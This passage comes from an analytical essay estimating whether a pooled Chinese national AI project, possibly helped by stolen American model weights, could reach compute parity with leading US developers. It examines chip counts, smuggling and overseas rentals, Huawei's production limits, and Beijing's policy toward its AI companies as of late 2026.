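| Dean, for December 2027 | 13% | 90% | 12% | 20% | 1.7 times |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, for August 2027 | 10% | 75% | 7.5% | 20% | 2.7 times |

In the first two rows, the forecast with the higher national share has the lower pooled fraction, so the two results are nearly the same. The forecasts are related and come from overlapping groups of people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

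A shorter AI Futures Project summary of the scenario comes closest to claiming parity. It says the Centralized Development Zone alone has 10% of the world's compute in 2026, similar to a single top American laboratory. In the full scenario, the zone has only 40% of China's compute in February 2027, which would be about 5% of the world's.

### What theft adds

In *AI 2027*, the theft removes most of China's six-month lag at once, but the lag then grows again because China has less compute. Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives a rough estimate of how long the benefit lasts. The table shows how long China would take to fall six months behind again if the theft brought it exactly level, neither side learned anything more from the other, and each moved at a constant pace. In the middle column, both sides have equally good human researchers in equal numbers. In the last column, AI running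 on each side's own chips does all of that side's research.

| Chinese project's compute | Human researchers | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| A fifteenth of the leader's (no pooling) | 9 months | 6 months |
| Half the leader's | 22 months | 12 months |
| Two-thirds of the leader's | 36 months | 18 months |

With automated research, pooling doubles or triples the useful life of the stolen model. The theft can also raise *e* in the parity formula by making the pool more productive. For example, Agent-2 improves DeepCent's training code.

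The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the pace of research stays constant. A better model does research faster, so a small lead in models becomes a larger lead in pace. By August 2027 in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, DeepCent's models make research 10 times faster and OpenBrain's make it 25 times faster, even though both companies had Agent-2 six months earlier. A thief is also unlikely to start exactly level, because the victim is already training a successor. The thief might therefore fall behind even with equal compute.

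Further thefts could let the thief catch up again, but Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, expects the American government to discover the first theft within a month and help OpenBrain tighten its security.

### Catching up and overtaking

Theft alone cannot put the thief ahead. To overtake the leading developer, the pooled project has to move faster for long enough to close the remaining gap. If it starts two months behind, it needs 20 months to catch up at a pace 10% faster, or eight months at a pace 25% faster.

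If research is fully automated and of equal quality, moving 25% faster takes 25% more compute. Even if China pooled its entire 15% share with no loss of efficiency, it would have that advantage only if the leading developer held 12% or less. In Dean's forecast, the leader passes 12% during 2026. Overtaking through compute would therefore require China's share to be larger, or the American industry to stay more divided, than in these forecasts.

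Better ideas could make up for some of the missing chips. Epoch AI points out that a laboratory with little compute can more easily overtake the leaders if discoveries spread to it from rivals with more. Discoveries spread when researchers change jobs or gossip, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to work out how. But the thief would also need to make discoveries of its own and keep the victim from learning them.

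A pooled project might be good at keeping secrets. In Dean's security forecast, China protects its research better than the United States for part of 2027, because it started centralising earlier and has most of its work in one zone. American data centres are more scattered, and the last Chinese spy stays in place until August. For a few months, discoveries would flow mostly towards China. Dean expects the advantage to disappear by the end of the year, as stronger American models take over more security work.

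## The view that China has too few chips for pooling to matter

In the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a pooled Chinese project fell somewhat short of the leading American developer. A harsher view is that China now has so few chips that the fraction it pools hardly matters. On this view, even if Beijing commandeered every chip it could, the project would have less compute than OpenAI alone. Whether this was true at the end of 2025 depended on how one counted smuggled and rented chips. A year later, it is probably true if one counts only the chips inside China, and an American rule from November 2026 could cut off access to many of the chips outside it.

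### The count at the end of 2025

OpenAI probably had more compute than any other AI developer at the end of 2025. Its compute is also the easiest to estimate, because it has disclosed its electricity capacity, which tripled that year to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is second, at 1.58 million. Its range is wider, 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between the laboratory and its other businesses. Anthropic had about 1.2 million.

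China's total is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, researchers start from chipmakers' revenue, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases, then run many simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers. The 5% includes Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold to Chinese customers, but not smuggled chips, chips rented abroad or chips made by smaller Chinese companies.

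Whether China could match the American leader by pooling can depend on the unit used to measure compute. The compute forecast for the *Europe 2031* scenario uses the same data but gives China an 11.5% share, because it measures compute in gigawatts of electricity. To match an American leader with 15%, China would need 130% of its compute, so even pooling all of it would not be enough. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the chips already running, but only about 9% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. To match a 9% share, China would need to pool only about three-quarters of its compute.

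Neither result means much, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for 81,000 H100-equivalents, about twice as much power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI has. Even pooling all of China's compute would not be enough, because its share is only 5%.

Comparing numbers of chips avoids the problem of shares. The table below shows how much of its compute China would have had to pool to match OpenAI at the end of 2025, assuming that pooling wasted none of it. The figures with and without smuggled chips come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and the total that includes rented chips comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

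| Chips counted as China's | H100-equivalents | Pooled fraction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | 1.2 million | 145% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.9 million | 94% |
| All of these, plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 62% |

Counting smuggled chips, China would have had just enough compute to match OpenAI if it had pooled nearly every AI chip in the country. A 10% loss of efficiency would have left it short. Counting rented chips as well, it would have had somewhat more compute than it needed.

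Both estimates have wide error ranges. ChinaTalk's 90% range for China runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The required fraction is 26% at the ends of the two ranges that most favour China, and 121% at the opposite ends.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

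Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents leaving legitimate supply chains, most of them in two cases. Employees of the American server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted about 141,000, and another 111,000 seem to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI guessed that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade and, after allowing for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, estimated the total at about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers inside China by the volume each one sells, which gave about 700,000.

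The detection rate matters a great deal but is little more than a guess, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. Customs records offer some support for large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

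Smuggled chips are among the best in China, so a national project would want them for training. But Nvidia wouldn't service them, and their owners have reasons not to tell anyone, including their own government, exactly what they have.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting servers in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that they had access to about 1 million H100-equivalents this way, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up the known clusters, including a large one that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and then allowed for unknown ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the figure between 670,000 and 9 million, a wide range that mainly reflects how little anyone outside the cloud companies knows.

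Chinese companies seem able to use these servers for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same data centre and doesn't have to reach Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

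For a thief, the bigger obstacle to using rented chips abroad is lack of control. The technology site Tom's Hardware points out that customers share rented capacity and depend on other companies' schedules. Beijing also can't order the owner of a data centre in Johor to hand over chips, as it could a company in Hangzhou. Copying stolen American weights onto foreign servers would risk discovery, and the operator could cut the project off. It would be safer for Chinese companies to move ordinary work to rented chips abroad and free their chips at home for the project, although China's limits on exporting user data would hinder this.

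The Carnegie Endowment noted in May 2026 that the US Commerce Department could restrict remote access to exported chips by attaching conditions to them, but had not done so in the past. That changed on November 19 with a new rule that requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

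*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses its overseas access entirely. But the rule is just over two weeks old, and it requires licences for rentals rather than banning them. Its effect will depend on how many licences the government grants and how well it can tell who is renting.

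### Why Huawei cannot fill the gap

China could escape these restrictions by making enough chips of its own, but it is far from doing so. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, would make 1.5 million of them that year, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By these estimates, Huawei would make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but supply less than 4% as much computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also forecast that Huawei would supply 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and expected the figure to fall to 2% in 2027. It calculated that even a hundredfold increase in production by then would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output.

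The immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified this memory as the bottleneck. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

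Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest depend on old stock and smuggled memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

China's memory makers are expanding quickly, so the memory gap should narrow. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's Chinese suppliers can provide in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028.

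By then, lithography will hold Huawei back more. Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon, and export controls keep the most advanced ones out of China. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can therefore fit only about half as many transistors in the same area as its Taiwanese rival TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is also packing more silicon into each chip. It gets 2.7 times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory in 2026, and should get 9 times as much in 2028. Multiplying the two gaps gives Nvidia about 200 times as much compute as Huawei could make with Chinese memory in 2026, and about 100 times as much in 2028.

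Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger data centre has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 alone has more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

Washington could close much of the gap by allowing more exports. CFR calculated that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make at home until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so a sale of that size would have more than doubled the compute inside China. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to about zero.

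The brokerage Bernstein is more optimistic about Chinese production. It projects that China's supply of AI chips could exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to the technology site Wccftech. Even if that happens, it wouldn't show that China had caught up, because a country can produce more chips than its customers are willing to buy and still own far fewer than its rival.

### China's official count

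The Chinese government publishes its own figure. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported that the country had 2,185 exaflops of "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier. One exaflop is a quintillion calculations a second. The figure means little without the precision of the calculations, since AI chips typically handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Xinhua specifies 16-bit, so at 990 trillion operations a second for each H100 the total comes to

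$$\frac{2{,}185 \times 10^{18}}{990 \times 10^{12}} \approx 2.2 \text{ million H100-equivalents}$$

At 8-bit precision the same number of exaflops would have been only 1.1 million.

Chinese officials don't quite agree. The head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400 exaflops for the same date, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). For the end of 2025, CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) cites a government figure of 1,590 exaflops. If that figure is also 16-bit, it equals 1.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's estimates for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million, and Epoch AI's to 1.9 million.

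These counts agree surprisingly closely, given that they start from such different records. Some of the agreement could be luck, since the government doesn't say whether its total includes smuggled chips, or old and weak ones that the analysts would ignore.

The growth rate needs more caution. An increase of 177% means China added about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in a year, well over 1.5 times what Huawei should make in 2026. Smuggled chips and smaller Chinese manufacturers could explain the difference. Officials might also be counting machines they had missed before, since the ministry is building an automated system to monitor capacity nationwide.

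Such growth also does not mean that China is catching up, because worldwide sales of AI computing power are growing at a similar rate. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China's capacity grew 2.8-fold in the year to June, according to the ministry's figures. The other official series grew by 50.9% in the first half of 2026, which is 2.3-fold at an annual rate.

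Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that China would have 3 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, so the ministry's count of 2.2 million is about a quarter lower. But their scenario draws on Dean's forecast of China's share, which includes chips rented abroad. Adding ChinaTalk's figure of 1 million for rented chips to the ministry's count brings the total to 3.2 million.

The scenario's figures for China are also close to Epoch AI's estimates. In it, Huawei supplies 800,000 H100-equivalents in a year and smugglers supply 450,000, while Epoch AI estimates 880,000 from Huawei in 2026 and 480,000 from smugglers in 2025. The forecast was less accurate about the rest of the world. Dean expected the world's chipmakers together to produce 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Nvidia alone should come close to that, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped another 2 million in the third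 quarter.

### The comparison at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's estimates of individual developers' compute stop at the end of 2025, but OpenAI's can be roughly extended to 2026. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, three times its 2025 budget. If its compute also tripled, it would have about 5.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. That may be too low, because its compute roughly quadrupled in each of the two previous years.

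Adding Huawei's 2026 output and another 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to Epoch AI's figure of 1.9 million for China gives 3.2 million. Extending the official figures at their recent pace gives about the same total. China would then have to pool more than 160% of the chips inside its borders to match OpenAI. If it pooled 75%, as in *AI 2027*, the project would have 46% of OpenAI's compute.

To reach parity, the project would need every chip in the country and another 2 million H100-equivalents from abroad, twice as many as ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies were renting. The companies could have doubled their rentals in such a fast-growing market, but the November rule is aimed at these chips.

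This view is probably right that pooling wouldn't bring China to parity with OpenAI, but pooling could still help. A Chinese company with a tenth of the country's compute would have about 6% of OpenAI's, while the pool would have 46%. Under Greenblatt's formula, with equally good human researchers on both sides, pooling would raise the pace of research from 28% of OpenAI's to 70%. That would keep a stolen model useful for much longer.

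### What the project would use its chips for

OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers. If it continued to do so, a Chinese project devoted entirely to research would need to match only the other half. By the end of 2026, that half would be about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, or 81% of the chips inside China.

China might even be able to spare nearly that many. ChinaTalk also estimated the country's compute from the work its chips do, and concluded that all of China's AI services, from chatbots to surveillance, needed only about 431,000 H100-equivalents. That was less than a quarter of the compute inside China at the end of 2025. But OpenAI could respond by moving chips from customers to research, which it could do much faster than Beijing could assemble a national project, though it would lose revenue.

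Counting in H100-equivalents also hides one of China's strengths, because the unit doesn't measure memory speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, limiting its arithmetic speed to satisfy export controls but giving it fast memory. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for running models. If each H20 counted as a full H100, China's total would rise by almost 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

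A thief who wants to run thousands of copies of a stolen model is therefore less short of chips than one who wants to train its successor. But if those copies work as researchers, their experiments will need fast arithmetic, and H20s are slow at it.

### If progress is slower

The AI Futures Project expects China to do better if the decisive period comes in the 2030s, but on Epoch AI's figures, its position would get worse first. China's share of the world's compute, excluding rented chips, would fall to about 3% by the end of 2028 if Nvidia made 50 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and nearly 100 million in 2028, Huawei made about 1 million a year, and smuggling continued at its 2025 rate. A leading developer with 10% of the world's compute would then have more than three times as much as the entire country.

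China's chip supply might begin to recover around 2030. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year if Chinese memory production grows very rapidly. That would be up to 20 times its 2026 output, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei plans to release its first AI chip with stacked layers of processing circuits in 2030, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until later. A delay of two or three years would therefore hurt a Chinese project, but a delay of ten might help it a great deal.

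### The missing number

ChinaTalk is confident that its estimate is within a factor of ten of the truth, but thinks it very unlikely to be much more accurate than that. Its counts of chips and of workloads, which two analysts worked on separately, both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk's workload calculation starts with 237,000 H100-equivalents running services around the clock. It raises this to 558,000 to account for idle time and training chips, then divides by 20%, a guess at the share of all Chinese chips that are busy at any moment. This seems to count some of the idle time twice. Dividing only the work in progress by 20% gives about 1.4 million. Even without this correction, the result would be 5.6 million if the guess were 10% and 1.9 million if it were 30%.

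Estimates of the compute inside China at the end of 2025 now range from 1.6 million to 1.9 million. Much less is known about how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad and how much of it they will keep under the November rule. Cloud companies could mostly answer this from their billing records, but ChinaTalk asked the four major American ones and learned nothing. ChinaTalk wants the government to require these companies to identify their customers and report what they find.

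A reliable count of those rentals would do more than any other measurement to settle whether China has enough chips. If OpenAI has about 5 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies rent fewer than 2 million, a national project would fall short even if it pooled every chip China has at home and rents abroad. If they rent 4 million or more, China has enough chips for parity, provided Beijing can direct the rented ones, which are in other countries and belong to someone else.

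## Whether Beijing would merge its AI companies

How many chips a Chinese national project could get depends on who controls them as well as how many the country has. Private companies that compete fiercely with each other own most of the good ones. Beijing has the power to overrule these companies, but analysts of Chinese technology policy disagree about when it would. Most think it currently gets more from competing companies than it would from a merged one. By early December 2026, Beijing had increased its control over the industry in several ways, but no merger had become public.

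### Why Beijing might keep them apart

A merger might not serve Beijing's goals for AI. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities. A national project would take chips away from those uses.

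In The Wire China, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes Chinese policy as "platform state capitalism", in which the government runs the technology industry much as a company runs an online marketplace. The government attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another and makes it hard for them to leave. The national AI fund, which started in 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), invests in everything from chip design to applications. Zhang thinks the fund is interested in DeepSeek less to pick a champion than to get popular models running on Chinese chips, which would bring customers to Huawei. The owner of a marketplace wants many sellers, so this strategy gives Beijing little reason to merge its AI companies.

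*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes the rivalry that a merger would have to end. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. The companies poach one another's researchers. More than thirty provincial governments back their own favourites, and Anhui province's AI plan gives competition with other regions, rather than national security, as the reason for its investments. If Beijing chose one company to lead a national project, provinces that had backed other companies would lose out, as would the companies that had to give up their chips.

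Lin, a former CIA analyst, doubts that Beijing has the AI market under control. Beijing launched a campaign against ruinous price competition in 2025, but DeepSeek later announced a permanent 75% price cut. Still, taking chips might be easier than stopping a price war, because only a handful of China's AI companies, which Lin counts at about 5,100, own large numbers of good chips.

Beijing has also tried heavy-handed control before. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, traces the crackdown of 2020 to 2022. Regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders realized that Chinese companies had fallen behind while the economy was weakening. In 2023 regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI after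 experts and companies objected.

Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. This pattern doesn't clearly predict what Beijing would do after a theft. Officials would see from the stolen model how far their own companies trailed, which has been a reason to loosen control. But they would also have a frontier model, which might make them confident enough to tighten it.

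### Why a strategic weapon might be different

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, a Jamestown Foundation analysis, Johnson (2025) argues that Beijing is pursuing general-purpose AI as well as AI adoption. He traces this pursuit from the 2017 national plan to an April 2025 meeting at which Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to win the advantage in AI. Under what the Party calls the "new national system", the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance must turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale.

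Chan cites the government's AI Plus initiative as evidence that Beijing wants AI adoption, while Johnson cites it as evidence that Beijing wants AGI. Chan's reading is more literal, since the document's goals include AI agents, scientific models and wide use across the economy, and Johnson infers the pursuit of AGI from these. But Johnson also argues that Beijing sees adoption and frontier research as supporting each other. If that is right, officials could shift the emphasis towards research without abandoning their policy.

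Even in Johnson's account, companies follow a common plan but remain separate. The nearest thing to pooling is a set of measures adopted by the city of Beijing in 2023 that called for combining and managing computing power across several cloud providers. The national computing network is a much larger attempt to do the same.

China's drive to make its own chips is a better precedent for a merger. Chan's testimony compares it to the Manhattan Project, with Huawei coordinating a network of chip factories and equipment makers. Beijing stepped up this effort after American controls cut Chinese companies off from foreign technology that none of them could replace alone. AI models do not yet require such coordination, because private Chinese laboratories keep producing good ones within months of the American leaders. If those laboratories fell further behind, or if one model became a decisive weapon,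 Beijing might organise AI research the way it has organised chipmaking.

### Four forecasts from July 2026

Four writers at ChinaTalk gave numerical estimates of what the state would do once a Chinese company built a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. The state might let the company release the model freely. It might give ministries and trusted companies access first, then gradually extend it to others. Or it might keep the full model for itself and back the developer as a national champion, giving it computing power from its rivals.

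| Writer | Free release | Staged release | State-held champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Aqib gave the lowest odds of a state-held champion because Beijing had recently let companies release strong models. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come out with no sign of close official scrutiny, and Xi had just praised openness at a conference in Shanghai. Jordan thought Xi had learned from the technology crackdown that he can't rely on the state for breakthroughs, and expected tighter regulation, minority state investment and "golden shares" (small stakes that carry special powers). Lily reasoned that private companies had already built such good models that the Party might doubt it could do better.

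Irene Zhang based her much higher figure on China's history of hiding large strategic projects, including its nuclear weapons and satellite programme. From the 1960s, the "Third Front" campaign built whole cities in remote western regions to hide defence industries from the Americans and Soviets. A model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory, since nobody outside China knows how much compute it has or which chips are in which building. Zhang also noticed that officials had begun to talk about preventing AI risks before they spread, which suggested to her that they wouldn't simply let a dangerous model out.

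A national AI project would be hard to staff. China has few star AI researchers, they know one another, and many have lived abroad. Beijing might distrust them but would have no one else to hire, so Irene Zhang imagined officials absorbing part of Z.ai rather than building a secret laboratory from scratch.

The four estimates average 22.5%. They are guesses by colleagues who had been debating one another and who all assumed that the powerful model already existed. The scenario they considered is also milder than the merger in *AI 2027*, because Z.ai's rivals survive and keep most of their staff, so a full merger should be less likely. Irene Zhang added that the outside world would probably never find out about a secret model. If so, a few months without news should hardly lower her estimate, which makes it difficult to test.

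### What could trigger a takeover

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from 2026, lists five developments that might make Beijing consider harsher measures:

- One laboratory becomes indispensable but resists the state's guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety incident or political trouble.
- A war, a crisis over Taiwan or new sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
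- American companies cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
- Beijing loses control of the computing layer, for example because its companies rely on data centres abroad.

Some of these triggers had already occurred to a degree by late 2026. Chinese engineers at the same Shanghai conference said that frontier training still relied largely on advanced foreign chips reached through partners abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The American rule of November 19 now threatens that access. Mythos had alarmed Chinese officials since the spring. Beijing responded by adding controls, with no known seizure, so either the triggers need to be stronger or Beijing believes its existing powers are enough.

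An essay in The Cairo Review lists four possible triggers for the US government to take more control over AI companies. A model might cross a recognised danger threshold in hacking, biology or automated research. Officials might learn of a major advance too late. The armed forces might come to depend on a private model, or there might be a shock from a rival, such as a Chinese breakthrough. The essay predicts that American AI companies will end up more like defence contractors, privately owned but closely tied to the state.

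It also predicts that China would begin with tighter licensing, compulsory government access to models, partnerships with state companies and control over who gets compute. If officials decide which company may use which chips, the compute is already pooled, whoever owns the companies. Observers who watch only for an announced nationalisation could therefore miss the pooling.

### The levers Beijing already has

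Most controls Beijing has used on AI companies stop something from leaving the country. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China. Lin describes this as the first time China used its security review of foreign investment to undo a completed takeover.

*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that leading researchers at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. Reuters could not verify the report, but it is consistent with 2025 reports, cited by Singer and Sheehan, that some DeepSeek employees had surrendered their passports and that provincial officials were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

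Licensing is Beijing's newest option for controlling its AI companies. At meetings reported in early July 2026, officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, Reuters via The Straits Times, 2026). According to one of Reuters' sources, officials also considered treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who may fund start-ups.

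The draft rules that followed in October were milder. They would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some models and computing clusters, but leave most AI technology free to export. They would also exempt foreign customers who use a Chinese model through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies already have to register some transfers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and won the right to release models openly and license them abroad.

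Beijing has also intervened in companies' ownership and their choice of chips. During the crackdown, state bodies took board seats at some technology companies. More recently, Lin writes, officials have blocked companies from buying advanced American chips that they could legally import, to steer orders to Huawei. Of these measures, this comes closest to what a pool would require, because it shows that officials can shape what individual companies buy. But it is easier to stop a company from buying chips than to take away chips it already uses to serve paying customers. So far, none of these measures is known to have moved many chips from one company to another.

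### DeepSeek's money as a test case

Beijing would have the most reason to absorb DeepSeek. It became China's best-known AI developer in early 2025, had never taken outside investment and badly needed chips. Its two funding rounds in 2026 gave the state an opportunity to take control.

In June many people expected a state fund to lead DeepSeek's first funding round. Instead the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) presents this as a way for Liang to keep control. The national AI fund, which Lin had expected to lead the round, contributed about 980 million yuan, enough to buy about 0.25% of the company at its valuation of 400 billion yuan.

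The state-backed share of DeepSeek's funding rose from 2% in June to 27% in the autumn, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The new investors included the state telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the state-owned chipmaker SMIC.

| | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
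| Valuation afterwards | About 400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang, about 20 billion yuan | Tencent and the battery maker CATL, about 10 billion yuan each |
| State-backed share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| Votes for outside investors | None, except for the national AI fund | None |

The company registry shows how Liang kept control. The autumn investors own shares in a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Liang's own company now holds just 0.0001% of that partnership, down from 83.33%, but it remains the managing partner, as 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) reports. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, confirms that the investors have no votes. If state-backed investors supplied 27% of the partnership's money, they own about 4.7%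 of DeepSeek through it, but that stake gives them no control.

This is fairly good evidence that Beijing was not trying to take DeepSeek over. The company was short of chips and raising money, yet Beijing let state investors accept the same terms as Tencent. It is weaker evidence about how much influence Beijing has. Officials were already screening DeepSeek's investors in 2025, before the company had taken any outside money, so they evidently don't need shareholder votes to make it cooperate.

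DeepSeek may have wanted the state investors for its own reasons. Lin wrote in June that the company had begun to favour state-backed investors who could provide computing infrastructure over those offering only money. If China Mobile or China Telecom rents chips to DeepSeek on good terms, DeepSeek will gain some of the benefits of pooling through an ordinary contract. It is not publicly known whether either company has promised to do so.

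Money alone would buy DeepSeek only a small share of China's AI compute. During the four months of the autumn round, the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. If DeepSeek spent all 105.5 billion yuan on these servers, it would get about 44,000 chips. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, like the similar B200, they would total 111,000, or about 3.5% of the 3.2 million that China might have at home by the end of 2026. An order giving DeepSeek half the country's chips would provide about fourteen times as much compute.

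### How the *AI 2027* forecast has held up

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that China would start nationalising AI research in mid-2026, so we can now compare their scenario with events.

| *AI 2027*, by the end of 2026 | Public record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The state has nationalised AI research | Tighter rules, but leading companies remain in private hands |
| Companies share weights and divide tasks under DeepCent | Companies publish many models but compete for customers and staff |
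| A collective has about half the country's compute | DeepSeek raises money to buy servers at soaring prices |
| Most new chips go to a secured site | No such site is publicly known |
| Top researchers are moving into one organisation | They need approval to go abroad but still work for rival companies |

On the public record, the forecast was wrong about nationalisation. The strongest evidence is that DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target, partly because of the price of servers. It would not have needed to do that if the state were handing out chips. DeepSeek is also preparing to sell shares on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to 郑, which would be odd for a company about to join a secret state collective.

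*AI 2027* was more accurate about the direction of policy. Beijing now treats leading researchers and models as national assets, and it has become more worried about American AI. *AI 2027* predicted that these concerns would lead to a merger, but so far they have led to something closer to what The Cairo Review calls "state steering".

A secret project could still exist. It might have borrowed researchers from several companies or obtained a few tens of thousands of chips without outsiders noticing. A collective with half of China's compute would be much harder to hide, because customers of the country's largest cloud companies would lose capacity.

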